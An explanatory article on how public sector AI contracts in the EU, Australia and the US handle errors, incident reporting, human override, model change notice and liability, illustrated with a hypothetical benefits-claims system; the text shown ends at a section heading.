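# What public sector AI contracts say about errors, liability and escalation

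## How governments buy AI and which contract documents exist

A public sector AI contract is an agreement in which a government body pays a company for an AI system or a service that relies on one. Purchases range from chatbots on government websites to tools that help officials decide cases. These contracts cover the same matters as any technology contract, such as price, delivery, security and termination, but AI raises some extra problems. A system can work as designed and still get some cases wrong. The seller may not have made the underlying model, and the model may change after signing.

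Since 2023, several public bodies and associations have published model clauses, which are contract wording that buyers can copy or adapt. The buyer is the public body, and the supplier is the company that signs the contract with it. Australian texts call the supplier the "seller" and American ones the "contractor". The model developer, which built the underlying AI model, is often a separate company that has no contract with the government.

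### The supply chain behind a claims system

A hypothetical benefits agency pays A$1 million a year for three years for a cloud system that sorts 100,000 benefit claims a month. The system runs on a model that another company developed. Over the full term, the agency pays A$3 million to sort 3.6 million claims, or about 83 cents a claim. If the system sorts 1% of them wrongly, it makes 1,000 errors a month and 36,000 over the contract.

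The agency's contract is with the supplier, which has a separate contract with the model developer and may well have accepted the developer's standard terms. If the developer retunes the model and this causes claims to be missorted, the agency ordinarily has no contractual right to demand anything from the developer. It has to go through the supplier, which can insist only on what its own contract with the developer allows.

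A drafter can make the supplier responsible for the other companies in its supply chain. A drafter can also use a flow-down, which is a duty to pass contract terms on to subcontractors and those other companies. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, drafted several versions of such terms in 2026. Its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined a "Service Provider" as any entity that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract, and made the contractor responsible for that entity's compliance. The June revision had separate sets of flow-down terms for model developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, as the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM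 Contractors*.

Nvidia's Bruce Andrews objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's final version moved toward that position by applying the flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, FedScoop, 2026).

In the claims system, whether the flow-down covers the developer could depend on where the model runs. If the supplier sends each claim to the developer's servers, the developer handles agency data and the terms should apply to it. If the supplier runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer never receives the claims and probably falls outside the flow-down, even though its model sorts them.

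### Routes of purchase

The simplest route is a direct contract, in which the agency describes what it needs, picks a supplier and negotiates. How much there is to negotiate depends on the product. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a team buying an off-the-shelf product can compare the vendor's standard licence with its own requirements and look for gaps. A team buying a customized or purpose-built product can write its requirements into the contract.

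Many agencies buy through a framework instead. A central body agrees general terms with many suppliers once, and individual agencies then place orders under those terms. Australia calls its frameworks panels and uses Digital Marketplace Panel 2 for digital services. GSA's largest framework is the Multiple Award Schedule. The central body can also update the terms for everybody, though this can spread weak terms too. GSA updates its terms through periodic "refreshes" of the Schedule, which, according to JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*, keep terms consistent among contractors who perform orders at different times.

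If the agency in the example bought its claims system from a reseller, the company that built the system, like the model developer, would not be a party to the agency's contract. Australia's contract template for cloud AI has an optional clause, 9.13, for reseller arrangements.

An agency sometimes acquires AI without setting out to buy it, when a vendor adds an AI feature to a word processor or case management system the agency already licenses. Drafters have found it hard to decide how to treat this case. Letson and colleagues note that GSA's June draft exempted language models inside common commercial products such as word processors, as well as AI functions incidental to the main purchase. By the end of September, GSA had reversed its position on office software, and the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to Will.

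Suppliers may also use AI in their own work. If a consultant prepares a report with a chatbot, for example, the agency that ordered it receives some AI output. GSA's March draft covered AI that a contractor used in performing the contract as well as AI that it delivered, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). The final clause generally excludes a contractor's internal tools, as long as the contractor doesn't deliver them to the government or give it access to them. Australia, by contrast, wrote a separate set of clauses for suppliers' own use of AI.

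### The EU model contractual clauses

A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first EU model contractual clauses for AI on 29 September 2023. The clauses had to be updated after the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI, on 13 June 2024. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version for high-risk AI that is aligned with the Act, a light version that buyers can customize for other systems, and a commentary on how to use both. The high-risk version dates from February 2025.

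None of these documents binds anyone until a buyer puts it in a contract. According to its disclaimer, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission", and whoever uses it bears full responsibility. The AI Act applies whether or not a buyer uses the clauses, so signing them doesn't prove compliance with the law.

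The clauses are also only part of a contract. A buyer attaches them as a schedule to a main agreement, which has to contain the ordinary commercial terms, such as the price. The parties fill in some of the substance themselves, in annexes specific to their project: Annex A describes the system, Annex B describes its data and intended purpose, and Annex G states the levels of accuracy and how to measure them. For the claims system, the parties would have to define "accurate sorting" in Annex G.

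The definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It therefore covers the claims system whether that system uses a language model or an older kind of statistical scoring that learns from past cases. An EU agency would probably need the high-risk version for it, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits.

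### The Australian clauses and template

Australia has two easily confused documents. One is the set of AI model clauses that the Commonwealth published on 17 March 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs federal digital purchasing arrangements, developed them with support from the government's legal service, AGS. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) explains that they have two sections, one for services in which the seller may use AI and one for bespoke AI systems. Buyers select the clauses that suit their risks, tailor them and insert them into a Digital Marketplace Panel 2 contract or another agreement, since the clauses are not a complete contract. AGS also suggests them as a resource for off-the-shelf systems, products with embedded AI, and automated decision tools that run on an algorithm rather than generative AI.

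The later document, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, marked Version 1, is a whole contract. It is about 176 pages long and has 60 clauses in six sections, plus schedules. It covers AI that the seller provides as a cloud service. It excludes software that the buyer runs on its own premises, for which the agency plans further templates.

Its AI clauses sit in Section 5, in two alternative sets:

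- Use Case 1 (clauses 37 to 42) is for a commercial off-the-shelf system. The buyer is responsible for refining the system and for monitoring those refinements, though the seller may install and integrate it.
- Use Case 2 (clauses 43 to 50) is for an off-the-shelf system where the seller also does the refining, configuring and monitoring, or for a bespoke system that the seller builds and delivers through the cloud.

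The claims system could fall under either use case, depending on who tunes it to the agency's claims and watches the results. The choice matters because the Use Case 2 clauses take up about twenty pages, compared with about ten for Use Case 1, and include extra clauses on intended use, reporting and the seller's own risk management system.

The template has no more legal force than the EU text. The Digital Transformation Agency provides it "as guidance only" and tells buyers to engage a legal adviser, assess the risks of their particular use and add clauses for any risks the template misses. Many clauses are labelled "Optional". Two contracts based on the template may therefore contain quite different protections.

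Most of those 176 pages are ordinary Commonwealth purchasing terms on matters such as invoicing, modern slavery and payment times, and a buyer who uses Section 5 as intended keeps only one of the two sets. The length therefore conflicts less than it might seem with advice from the Open Contracting Partnership, which says a good contract is short and clear and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail.

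### The US memorandum and the GSA clause

In the United States, some documents on buying AI give instructions to federal agencies and reach suppliers only through the wording that agencies then put in contracts. One is memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued in April 2025. Another is the executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) discusses this order in *‘Hallelujah’*.

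GSA drafted a contract clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, under its own acquisition regulation (GSAR). Letson and colleagues date the first circulated draft to January 2026. GSA published a draft for comment on 6 March 2026, along with planned changes to the Multiple Award Schedule. Industry initially had two weeks to respond, but a GSA notice (2026) gives a later deadline of 3 April.

That draft covered all AI systems. On 17 June GSA published a rewritten version limited to large language models, which generate text in response to prompts. The official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), requested comments by 3 August, and GSA left open whether it would follow up with a deviation, a formal rule or both. It received more than 75 comments. Palantir wanted the rule withdrawn, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t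 fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed Microsoft and Nvidia among the other companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

GSA chose a deviation first, and on 28 September it added the final clause to an existing memorandum of class deviations. These are approved departures from the published regulation for a whole class of contracts. The original January memorandum, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, allows GSA's contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to use a deviation at once and requires them to use it from its effective date. The deviation stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

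The AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Existing AI contracts don't gain the new terms automatically, but contracting officers can choose to add them "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means giving the contractor something of value in return. GSA scheduled the clause to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, and a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come.

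According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agentic system, document tool or something similar, provided that the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause would cover the claims system if a US agency bought it through GSA and it used a language model to read the claims. The clause would not apply if the system used a conventional scoring model that produces only a number, though its errors might do claimants the same harm.

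The final clause replaces the March and June drafts, which show what GSA asked for before suppliers and civil society groups pushed back.

### Templates from outside national government

Associations have also written model clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership's guidance for procurement teams on what AI clauses might cover links to a template vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local agencies, and to a set of clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British body for technology lawyers. Neither association can require anyone to use its wording, but a city with a small legal team may find a template from other cities more useful than a federal clause written for federal procurement law.

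### Four questions for every text

These documents differ in length, legal force and the kinds of AI they cover, but the same four questions apply to each and to any signed contract.

1. Must the supplier report incidents? An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, as the particular contract defines it. An AI hazard is a circumstance that could lead to an incident but hasn't yet. Both differ from a security incident, which endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. If the claims system wrongly sorts 1,000 claims and nobody has broken into anything, a duty to report security incidents may not help the agency.

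2. Can a person override the system or stop it? An override is the power to disregard or reverse a particular output, such as the sorting of one claim. A circuit breaker halts the whole system at once. An official with only an override would have to correct those 1,000 claims one at a time while new ones kept arriving.

3. Must the supplier give notice of model changes? A model change means replacing, retraining, retuning or reconfiguring the model after the contract starts. In the claims example the developer may make the change, so the supplier can warn the agency only if it hears about the change itself.

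4. Who is liable for harm? A liability cap is the most that one party can be made to pay the other, and a carve-out is a type of loss to which the cap does not apply. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events or claims. For the claims agency, these terms decide how much of the cost of re-examining wrongly sorted claims and compensating claimants it can recover from a supplier that earns A$1 million a year.

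## Finding the terms that bind in a signed contract

To answer those four questions about a signed contract, a reader first has to work out what the parties agreed. A contract for a cloud system usually combines general terms, an order form, schedules, the supplier's description of its service and often a web page of the supplier's standard terms. These documents may contradict each other, and a clause that looks strong may depend on an annex that nobody filled in.

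### Which document prevails

An order of precedence is the rule that decides which document prevails when parts of a contract conflict. In clauses 4.1 and 4.2 of the Australian template, the Digital Transformation Agency ranks the parts like this:

1. the Contract Terms, which are the numbered clauses
2. the Contract Details, where the parties fill in dates, services and other specifics
3. the other schedules
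4. any other documents that the contract incorporates by reference.

A higher-ranking part of the contract prevails over a lower one only "to the extent of any inconsistency". Suppose the claims system's supplier attaches a service description that lets it retune the model at any time, while a higher-ranking numbered clause requires notice of changes. The supplier can still retune the model but must give notice.

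The ranking can also work against the buyer. The numbered clauses are general, but they rank one place above the Contract Details, which will often contain the terms an agency negotiates for its own project. If the agency negotiates a ten-day notice period there and a numbered clause allows thirty days, the supplier could argue that thirty days prevails. The agency could answer that the terms don't conflict, since a supplier that gives notice within ten days complies with both. Many clauses avoid this dispute by referring to the Contract Details for the specifics, as clause 3.1 does for the length of the contract.

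Clause 4.3 lets the parties add terms if the buyer agrees to them in writing and the parties set them out in Item 10 of the Contract Details. A supplier's negotiated concessions should therefore be in Item 10, which makes it a good place to start reading any contract based on the template. The order of precedence is "subject to clause 4.3", but clause 4.3 doesn't rank the added terms, so a careful drafter would state in each one which clause it replaces.

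Promises from outside the bundle are harder to enforce. The template has an "entire agreement" clause (18.16), which is normally meant to exclude earlier promises. If the claims agency chose its supplier because of a promise of 99% accuracy in a sales presentation, it should make sure the figure appears in the contract.

The EU clauses are a schedule to another agreement, so they leave the ranking to the buyer. That agreement also has to deal with liability, which the clauses don't cover. If the main agreement is the supplier's standard form and ranks its own terms above any schedule, an agency could complete the AI schedule carefully and still lose a dispute. The Commission's commentary suggests a structure for the whole contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol who studies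 public purchasing, found the commentary unhelpful on how to fit the pieces together.

### Terms the supplier puts online

Software companies often present their terms on a screen where the user must click "I agree" to continue (click-through or "click-wrap" terms). "Browse-wrap" terms sit on a website, and the company treats use of the product as acceptance. Either kind can add rules that the agency's negotiators never saw, and a company may reserve the right to rewrite them later.

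Under clause 4.4 of the Australian template, an addition to the contract has no effect unless it meets the conditions in clause 4.3. If the seller tries to apply terms by making a user click "I agree", "those terms will not be enforceable". Clause 4.5, which is optional, expressly applies the same rule to end user licence agreements, notices and similar documents. Clause 4.4 is already broad, so deleting clause 4.5 probably makes little difference to the buyer's protection, but keeping it prevents the seller from arguing that these documents aren't covered.

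Paragraph (b) of GSA's March draft instead provided that "this clause controls" in a conflict with the commercial terms of the contractor or a service provider. The draft also treated the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, giving the clause that schedule's rank in the order of precedence GSA already used for commercial purchases. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have displaced even seller terms that the government had already accepted.

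The June draft still gave the clause precedence over conflicting provisions in the contractor's policies, terms and commercial agreements, according to wording Wiley quoted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final version covers click-wrap and browse-wrap terms by name. GSA qualified this precedence, so anyone who relies on it should check the exact wording.

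The difference between the two approaches matters most where the government's own terms don't cover an issue. In Australia, a term that appears only on a click-through screen doesn't bind the buyer, while the GSA approach excludes such a term only if it conflicts with others that take priority. The March draft, for example, had no general rule on who pays for wrong outputs, so a supplier's standard liability limit could have applied unless another federal rule overrode it. But the GSA approach can also override terms that a buyer accepted in writing, whereas an Australian buyer who agrees to a bad term and lists it in Item 10 is bound by it.

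Neither approach deals with the model developer's own terms. Clause 4.4 addresses terms that "the Seller" tries to apply. If the claims system's login screen shows the developer's terms instead, the developer could argue that the official who clicked to accept them made a separate agreement with it, which clause 4.4 does not cover. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to remove any screens that show the developer's terms.

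The supplier faces a similar problem with its own AI provider. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every provision of the clause, even though it couldn't negotiate its click-through agreement with that provider. The government's terms would prevail over the company's terms, but they wouldn't change the company's agreement with the provider. When the June draft came out, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) suggested that contractors check whether their existing agreements with developers permitted the required flow-down.

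### Clauses that are missing or switched off

The Digital Transformation Agency labels a clause "Optional" if it adds detail that a purchase may not need or applies only to certain kinds of purchase. Some of the clauses relevant to the four questions have this label.

| Question | Clauses with no "Optional" label | Clauses labelled "Optional" |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Notification of incidents (38.3 or 44.4) | Audit of the seller's AI records (17.4) |
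| Override and stopping | Circuit breaker (38.4 or 44.5), human oversight (39.1 or 45.1) | Competence and expertise (39.2, Use Case 1 only) |
| Model changes | Information on the underlying model (38.2 or 44.3), continuous modifications (32.5) | Iterations (47.1, Use Case 2 only) |
| Liability | Limits on liability (12.1), indemnity (12.3) | Liquidated damages (5.12), cloud service warranties (18.2) |

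Liquidated damages are sums that the parties fix in advance for a particular breach. Detailed testing of the AI system (40.3 or 46.3) and risk management (42 or 50) are also optional, but an agency that sorts benefit claims seems to have little reason to leave them out.

A clause without the label isn't compulsory either, because the whole template is guidance. The signed contract probably won't show what the parties removed, so anyone judging it should compare it with the template to see what is missing.

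The light version of the EU model clauses poses a similar risk. Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the 2023 light version had no default wording on quality management, corrective actions, or compliance and audit, among other matters. A buyer who starts from it without having read the high-risk version may not notice the omissions.

In the United States, a signed contract can contain a clause that has no effect. Wiley describes GSA's final clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it does not apply if, for example, the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. Two agencies could therefore have identical wording in their contracts but different rights, depending on how their suppliers use AI.

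Individual orders can also change the terms of a framework. Paragraph (j) of the March draft allowed the parties to revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, data portability and change management when they placed an order, but not the terms on incident reporting, human oversight or the government's right to suspend the system. Someone reading a contract on those terms would have had to check the order before relying on any notice period for model changes, but could have relied on the framework for the incident reporting duty.

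### Annexes that nobody filled in

Article 8 of the EU high-risk clauses covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves the actual requirements to Annexes G and H. Sanchez-Graells found that Annex G was still blank and Annex H almost blank when the Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. In the 2023 version, the annexes on transparency and human oversight were also blank.

The template has blanks because the Commission can't know how accurate a particular agency's claims system needs to be, but blanks left in the signed contract cause problems. Suppose the system sorts 1% of claims wrongly. If the parties set a minimum accuracy of 99.5% in Annex G, the supplier is in breach. If they left Annex G empty, the agency has to persuade a court or an arbitrator that 99% falls short of an unwritten standard.

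Definitions can have the same effect. The clauses from the Society for Computers and Law have pro-supplier and pro-customer versions. Much of the pro-customer version requires the supplier to follow "Good Industry Practice", a phrase the parties have to define themselves. Sanchez-Graells warns that a supplier could therefore accept the pro-customer wording and then negotiate a definition so weak that the wording has no effect.

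A good template provides defaults for items the parties leave blank, as the Australian one does in places. If they don't specify a subscription period in Item 14, the supplier must provide the cloud service for the whole contract period. Clause 5.1 requires products and services to be fit for the purpose in Item 15 "(if any) and other known purposes", so the agency still has some protection if Item 15 is blank. But the parties can't determine from "known purposes" whether a 1% error rate is acceptable.

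### What 215 signed contracts contained

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) examines terms that some US states actually agreed to, rather than model clauses they could use. It sorts 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah into categories. Utah started many of the agreements through which states buy jointly. The provision counts in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

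| Category | Examples | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Force majeure, indemnification | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting obligations | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, breach notification, access controls | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 91 |

These shares add up to 87.7%. Kim and Kesari don't explain the other 12.3%, which is more than 460 provisions, or over twice the number in the transparency category. Their introduction describes an analysis of "thousands of state AI contracts", but the percentages come from 215 contracts. They identified over 1,000 AI contracts in the three states and don't explain how they picked those 215, so the results may not hold for the rest.

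At least 120 of the 215 contracts, well over half, had no fairness and accountability provision among those classified, because there were only about 91 such provisions in total. By the same reasoning, about 100 or more had no cybersecurity provision. The true numbers are probably higher, because some contracts will have had several provisions of the same kind.

The 77% figure is less informative than it looks, because all government contracts need rules on payment, delays and termination, even AI contracts with excellent safeguards. In the Australian template, for example, a buyer who keeps every clause except the alternative set for Use Case 2 has 52 clauses, only eight of which are in the AI section. The other 44 include some on security and audit that Kim and Kesari would presumably count as substantive, but many would be boilerplate.

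The boilerplate category also includes indemnification clauses, which matter a great deal, so Kim and Kesari's study can't show how often these contracts allocate liability, or to whom. Incident reporting might fall under "reporting obligations" or "breach notification", depending on the wording, and a duty to report a data breach doesn't necessarily cover wrongly sorted claims. The study has no separate category for stopping a system or for notice of model changes. Such terms could be in the unexplained 12.3% or in the boilerplate, or the contracts may not contain them.

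Counting provisions also doesn't measure how strong they are. A right to audit the supplier's records once a year with the supplier's permission would count the same as a right to inspect them at any time. Answering the four questions would require reading the contracts themselves. Kim and Kesari come closest to this with Michigan's unemployment system. They report that neither the original contract nor its replacement had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

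### How weak terms spread

Kim and Kesari also use a dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. EPIC identified 621 state AI contracts in 2023, covering all 50 states. The contracts had a median value of about $1 million and an average length of seven years.

More than four in five of the contracts went through NASPO ValuePoint, the shared purchasing programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One "lead state" runs the competition and negotiates a contract, and other states and local governments can then buy under it without repeating the process. This saves time and gives most of them more bargaining power than they would have alone.

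It also means that one negotiating team's mistake can affect dozens of governments. If the lead state forgets to ask for notice of model changes, a state that joins later won't have it either unless it negotiates the term for itself. Around 500 of the 621 contracts came through this one programme, though they don't necessarily share the same text, since ValuePoint covers many agreements with different suppliers. Good terms could spread the same way, so a lead state that added a strong incident clause would do more for AI purchasing than most individual agencies could.

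Long contracts prolong the effects of mistakes. A state that signed an average contract in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would be bound by its terms until 2028. Some states also acquire AI by renewing broader technology contracts that now include AI features, so the terms may predate those features. Kim and Kesari argue that a buyer loses most of its leverage after signing, because reopening the main terms is costly and legally complicated. They recommend shorter contracts, with renewal conditional on testing.

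Optional clause 3.3 of the Australian template gives a cloud subscription a fixed term, rules out automatic renewal and lets only the buyer extend it. But an extension under clause 3.2 keeps the existing terms unless both sides agree otherwise. An agency that wants better AI clauses should therefore ask for them before it sends the extension notice, which is due at least 20 business days before the contract ends.

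### Who uses the model clauses

EPIC collected its data in 2023, the year the first EU clauses came out and before the Australian and GSA texts existed. The dataset therefore mostly shows what states signed before they had model clauses to copy. It can't show whether the clauses have since improved anything.

Interest in the clauses is easier to document than their use. The GovAI Coalition, whose template agreement is available to any agency, has more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, but a member may never have put the template in a contract. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lawyer Alex Wall described the EU clauses as "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for contracts between private companies, but this is one practitioner's judgement and doesn't cover public buyers.

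When a San José department wants to buy a high-risk AI system, the city's Digital Privacy Office makes the vendor complete a disclosure form called an AI FactSheet, which covers training data, performance and update procedures, among other things. The city's cybersecurity and privacy teams then review the form, which gives the city information before it signs. Whether the vendor must keep to what it wrote depends on whether the contract incorporates the form and where the form ranks among the contract documents. In a contract based on the Australian template, a form incorporated only by reference would rank last.

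GSA contracting officers must use the GSA clause in the new contracts it covers, which should make it easier to study than the voluntary texts. A researcher could look for the voluntary texts in published contracts by searching for distinctive headings, such as the Australian "Circuit breaker – intervene or disengage the AI System".

### The argument over regulating by contract

In a post on the 2023 version of the EU clauses, Sanchez-Graells called them "primarily an empty regulatory shell" and argued that this emptiness lets suppliers shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them.

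Sanchez-Graells argues that the clauses require a system to be accurate and transparent but leave the meaning of those words to technical standards or to the annexes. If the buyer relies on standards, it depends on standard-setting bodies that may not aim for a high level of protection. If it uses the annexes, it has to negotiate their content with a supplier that knows far more about the technology, or ask the bidders to propose it. In each case the buyer becomes a "rule-taker", which Sanchez-Graells calls "regulatory tunnelling".

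A few buyers have the skill to fill in the annexes well, but Sanchez-Graells thinks they would have written similar terms anyway. The clauses would then add little for skilled buyers and give less skilled ones false confidence. Sanchez-Graells would prefer an independent authority that decides whether public bodies may buy particular AI systems and certifies the standards those systems must meet.

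There is also a decent case for using government contracts to set rules for AI. Kim and Kesari point out that a state can change its contracts without passing a law. The same companies sell to many governments, so a term that one government wins may be easier for the next to get. Standard clauses can also help smaller suppliers, which don't have staff to work out what each agency expects. There is some precedent in the UK, which has had some positive experience of using procurement for social goals such as environmental protection, although with mixed results, according to a Jotwell review of Sanchez-Graells's work.

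Sanchez-Graells's criticism seems right about accuracy, transparency and fairness, where a clause without a measurable standard gives the buyer little. It is weaker on procedural terms. A clause that voids click-through terms takes effect as soon as the parties sign it, without an annex or technical standard. So does a duty to report certain incidents within 72 hours or a right to switch the system off. The four questions are mostly about terms like these, and a small agency might well not have thought to ask for them. Sanchez-Graells accepts part of this, writing that model clauses help to establish "who needs to do what when", and notes with interest that the Society for Computers and Law's clauses include an off switch and a duty to roll back to an earlier version.

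An independent authority wouldn't replace the contract either. It could set a minimum accuracy for systems that sort benefit claims, but the agency would still need a contract that entitled it to be told when the model changed and to recover its costs. Sanchez-Graells envisages roughly this arrangement, in which regulation sets binding requirements and contracts divide the resulting duties, costs and risks. Until a regulator sets such requirements, the agency has to decide how many wrongly sorted claims it will accept and write that limit into the contract.

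## Defining an error in the contract

Suppose the claims system sorts 2% of claims wrongly, which is 2,000 of the 100,000 it receives each month. These errors are a breach of contract only if the supplier promised a lower error rate. If the supplier promised only 97% accuracy, the system is better than the contract requires. If the contract gives no figure, the agency has to rely on general duties, such as fitness for purpose.

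### Errors, faults, missed service levels and incidents

The Digital Transformation Agency's template has several terms for things that go wrong, and they have different consequences.

| Event | Meaning in the template | Do 2,000 wrongly sorted claims qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | No definition | Yes, if somebody checks the claims and finds the mistakes |
| Fault | A defect, error, malfunction or problem connected with a missed specification, a breach of the supplier's obligations or warranties, or a threat to the buyer's digital systems | Only if they fall short of a standard in the contract |
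| Service Level Failure | Performance below a minimum in Item 36 | Only if Item 36 has a minimum for accuracy |
| AI Incident | An event in which an AI system leads to harm | Probably, if claimants suffer harm, even if the supplier kept all its promises |

The supplier has to fix a Fault at its own cost, by default within five business days, unless the buyer's negligence or improper use caused it. This duty also covers a reasonably suspected Fault until somebody reasonably establishes that there isn't one. An agency with an accuracy figure in its contract could therefore demand a fix before it had proved the exact error rate. Without that figure, the agency would find it hard to specify the Fault it suspected.

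Clauses 38.5.1 and 44.6.1 might make a single error a breach, because they require the supplier to ensure that the AI system "does not cause harm to any person". Read literally, this covers one wrongly sorted claim that leaves somebody unable to pay the rent. But the clauses are about fairness, and the supplier could reply that nobody meant them to guarantee perfect accuracy, so an agency would be unwise to rely on them.

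### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU clauses

Article 8 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and article 9 extends this duty to the end of the agreement. The buyer has to enter the accuracy figures in Annex G.

If the buyer leaves Annex G empty, it can still use figures that other parts of the clauses require the supplier to produce. Article 2 requires the supplier to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the supplier must have chosen some figures before delivery. Under Annex D, the instructions for use must include the level of accuracy the buyer can expect and any known circumstances that might affect it. If the instructions for the claims system gave a figure of 99%, the agency could argue that 98% was not an appropriate level.

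But the supplier writes those instructions, and a cautious supplier would set the figure low. The agency would do better to ask for the test results during bidding and copy an acceptable figure from them into Annex G.

### Fitness for purpose and acceptance tests

The Australian template also begins with general duties. Clause 5.1 requires fitness for purpose and a high professional standard. These duties would help if the system sorted claims more or less at random, but they would help much less if it got 98% of them right.

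Optional clause 18.2 gives the buyer more protection. The supplier warrants that the cloud service will match what the supplier said about it during the procurement or in public, such as on a website. A promise of 99% accuracy in a sales presentation could therefore bind the supplier despite the entire agreement clause, provided the agency kept the slides as evidence. The supplier also warrants that the service will work no less favourably than any trial version. If the system sorted 99% of claims correctly in a trial, the agency could treat that result as the minimum standard, though the supplier might object that the trial claims were easier.

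An acceptance test checks a system before the buyer formally accepts it. Optional clause 5.7 lets the buyer ask the supplier for a test plan that includes test data, expected results and known shortcomings, or adopt its own. The pass marks are blank, so an agency that wants to test accuracy has to supply them.

An agency that copies the default periods in the template's notes could be deemed to have accepted the system more than two weeks before its live test ends. Clause 5.7.8 allows a live test, which lasts 45 days by default. Under clause 5.7.14, the buyer is deemed to have accepted the system if it doesn't announce a result within a set period, by default 20 business days, or about four weeks. The period for announcing a result should be longer than the test period.

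A test before acceptance also can't detect a later decline in performance. For Use Case 2, clause 46.2.4 requires the supplier's testing and monitoring to ensure that the system is fit for its intended use, with suggested wording on hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact) and model drift (a change in performance over time). Use Case 1 is weaker because clause 40.2.4 excuses the supplier from monitoring or testing outputs "solely based on Buyer AI Inputs and configurations". Every claim is a buyer input, so the supplier could argue that the exception covers most of what the claims system does.

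### Service levels that measure availability

A service level is a minimum standard for a running service, and a service credit is the price reduction the buyer gets when the supplier misses it. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests these minimums for cloud services:

- 99.5% uptime each month
- a response within one hour when most features are unavailable
- a resolution within three hours.

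These service levels all measure whether the system is running. A 99.5% uptime target allows 3.6 hours offline in a 30-day month. Suppose the claims system goes down once, and the supplier responds immediately and has it running again after two hours. Uptime is 99.7%, the supplier owes no credit, and the agency pays the full monthly price of about A$83,000 even though the system sorted 2,000 claims wrongly.

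Now suppose the system sorts every claim correctly but is offline for four hours on a Sunday night. Uptime is 99.4%, so the supplier misses the target and may owe a credit, although the only effect is that some claims wait until Monday.

The suggested minimum refers to uptime "at full functionality". The agency could argue that a system that sorts badly isn't fully functional, but the supplier would answer that every feature was available. The parties can more easily add accuracy to the service levels, which they write themselves in Item 36.

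### Truthfulness and neutrality in the GSA clause

GSA's standard is designed for language models that answer questions. GSA's March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system was truthful when users asked for facts or analysis, and that it acknowledged uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete or contradictory. The system also had to be neutral and nonpartisan.

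The June draft was stricter. It dropped the words about commercial efforts and required contractors to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Will reports that large technology companies objected to these "unbiased AI principles". In the final clause, GSA asks only for "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and Will says the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments has gone.

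A duty to make reasonable efforts concerns how the supplier works, so a wrong output doesn't necessarily breach it. A supplier that chose a good model and tested it carefully could comply even if the model sorted 2,000 claims wrongly every month. It is also unclear whether sorting a claim counts as answering a request for "factual information or analysis".

The government's right to run its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may be more useful to the claims agency. The final clause allows automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The agency could use the last item to test the system on old claims. But the clause as Will quotes it has no pass mark, so the agency would learn the error rate but gain no right to a lower one. The agency's main leverage would be its right to suspend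 use of the model.

GSA's drafts also let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Under the June version, the government had to reveal them only if it took action against a contractor over biased AI, according to Pullin and colleagues. Secrecy prevents a supplier from tuning its system to the test, but also from pointing out errors in the government's answers.

### An accuracy term for the claims system

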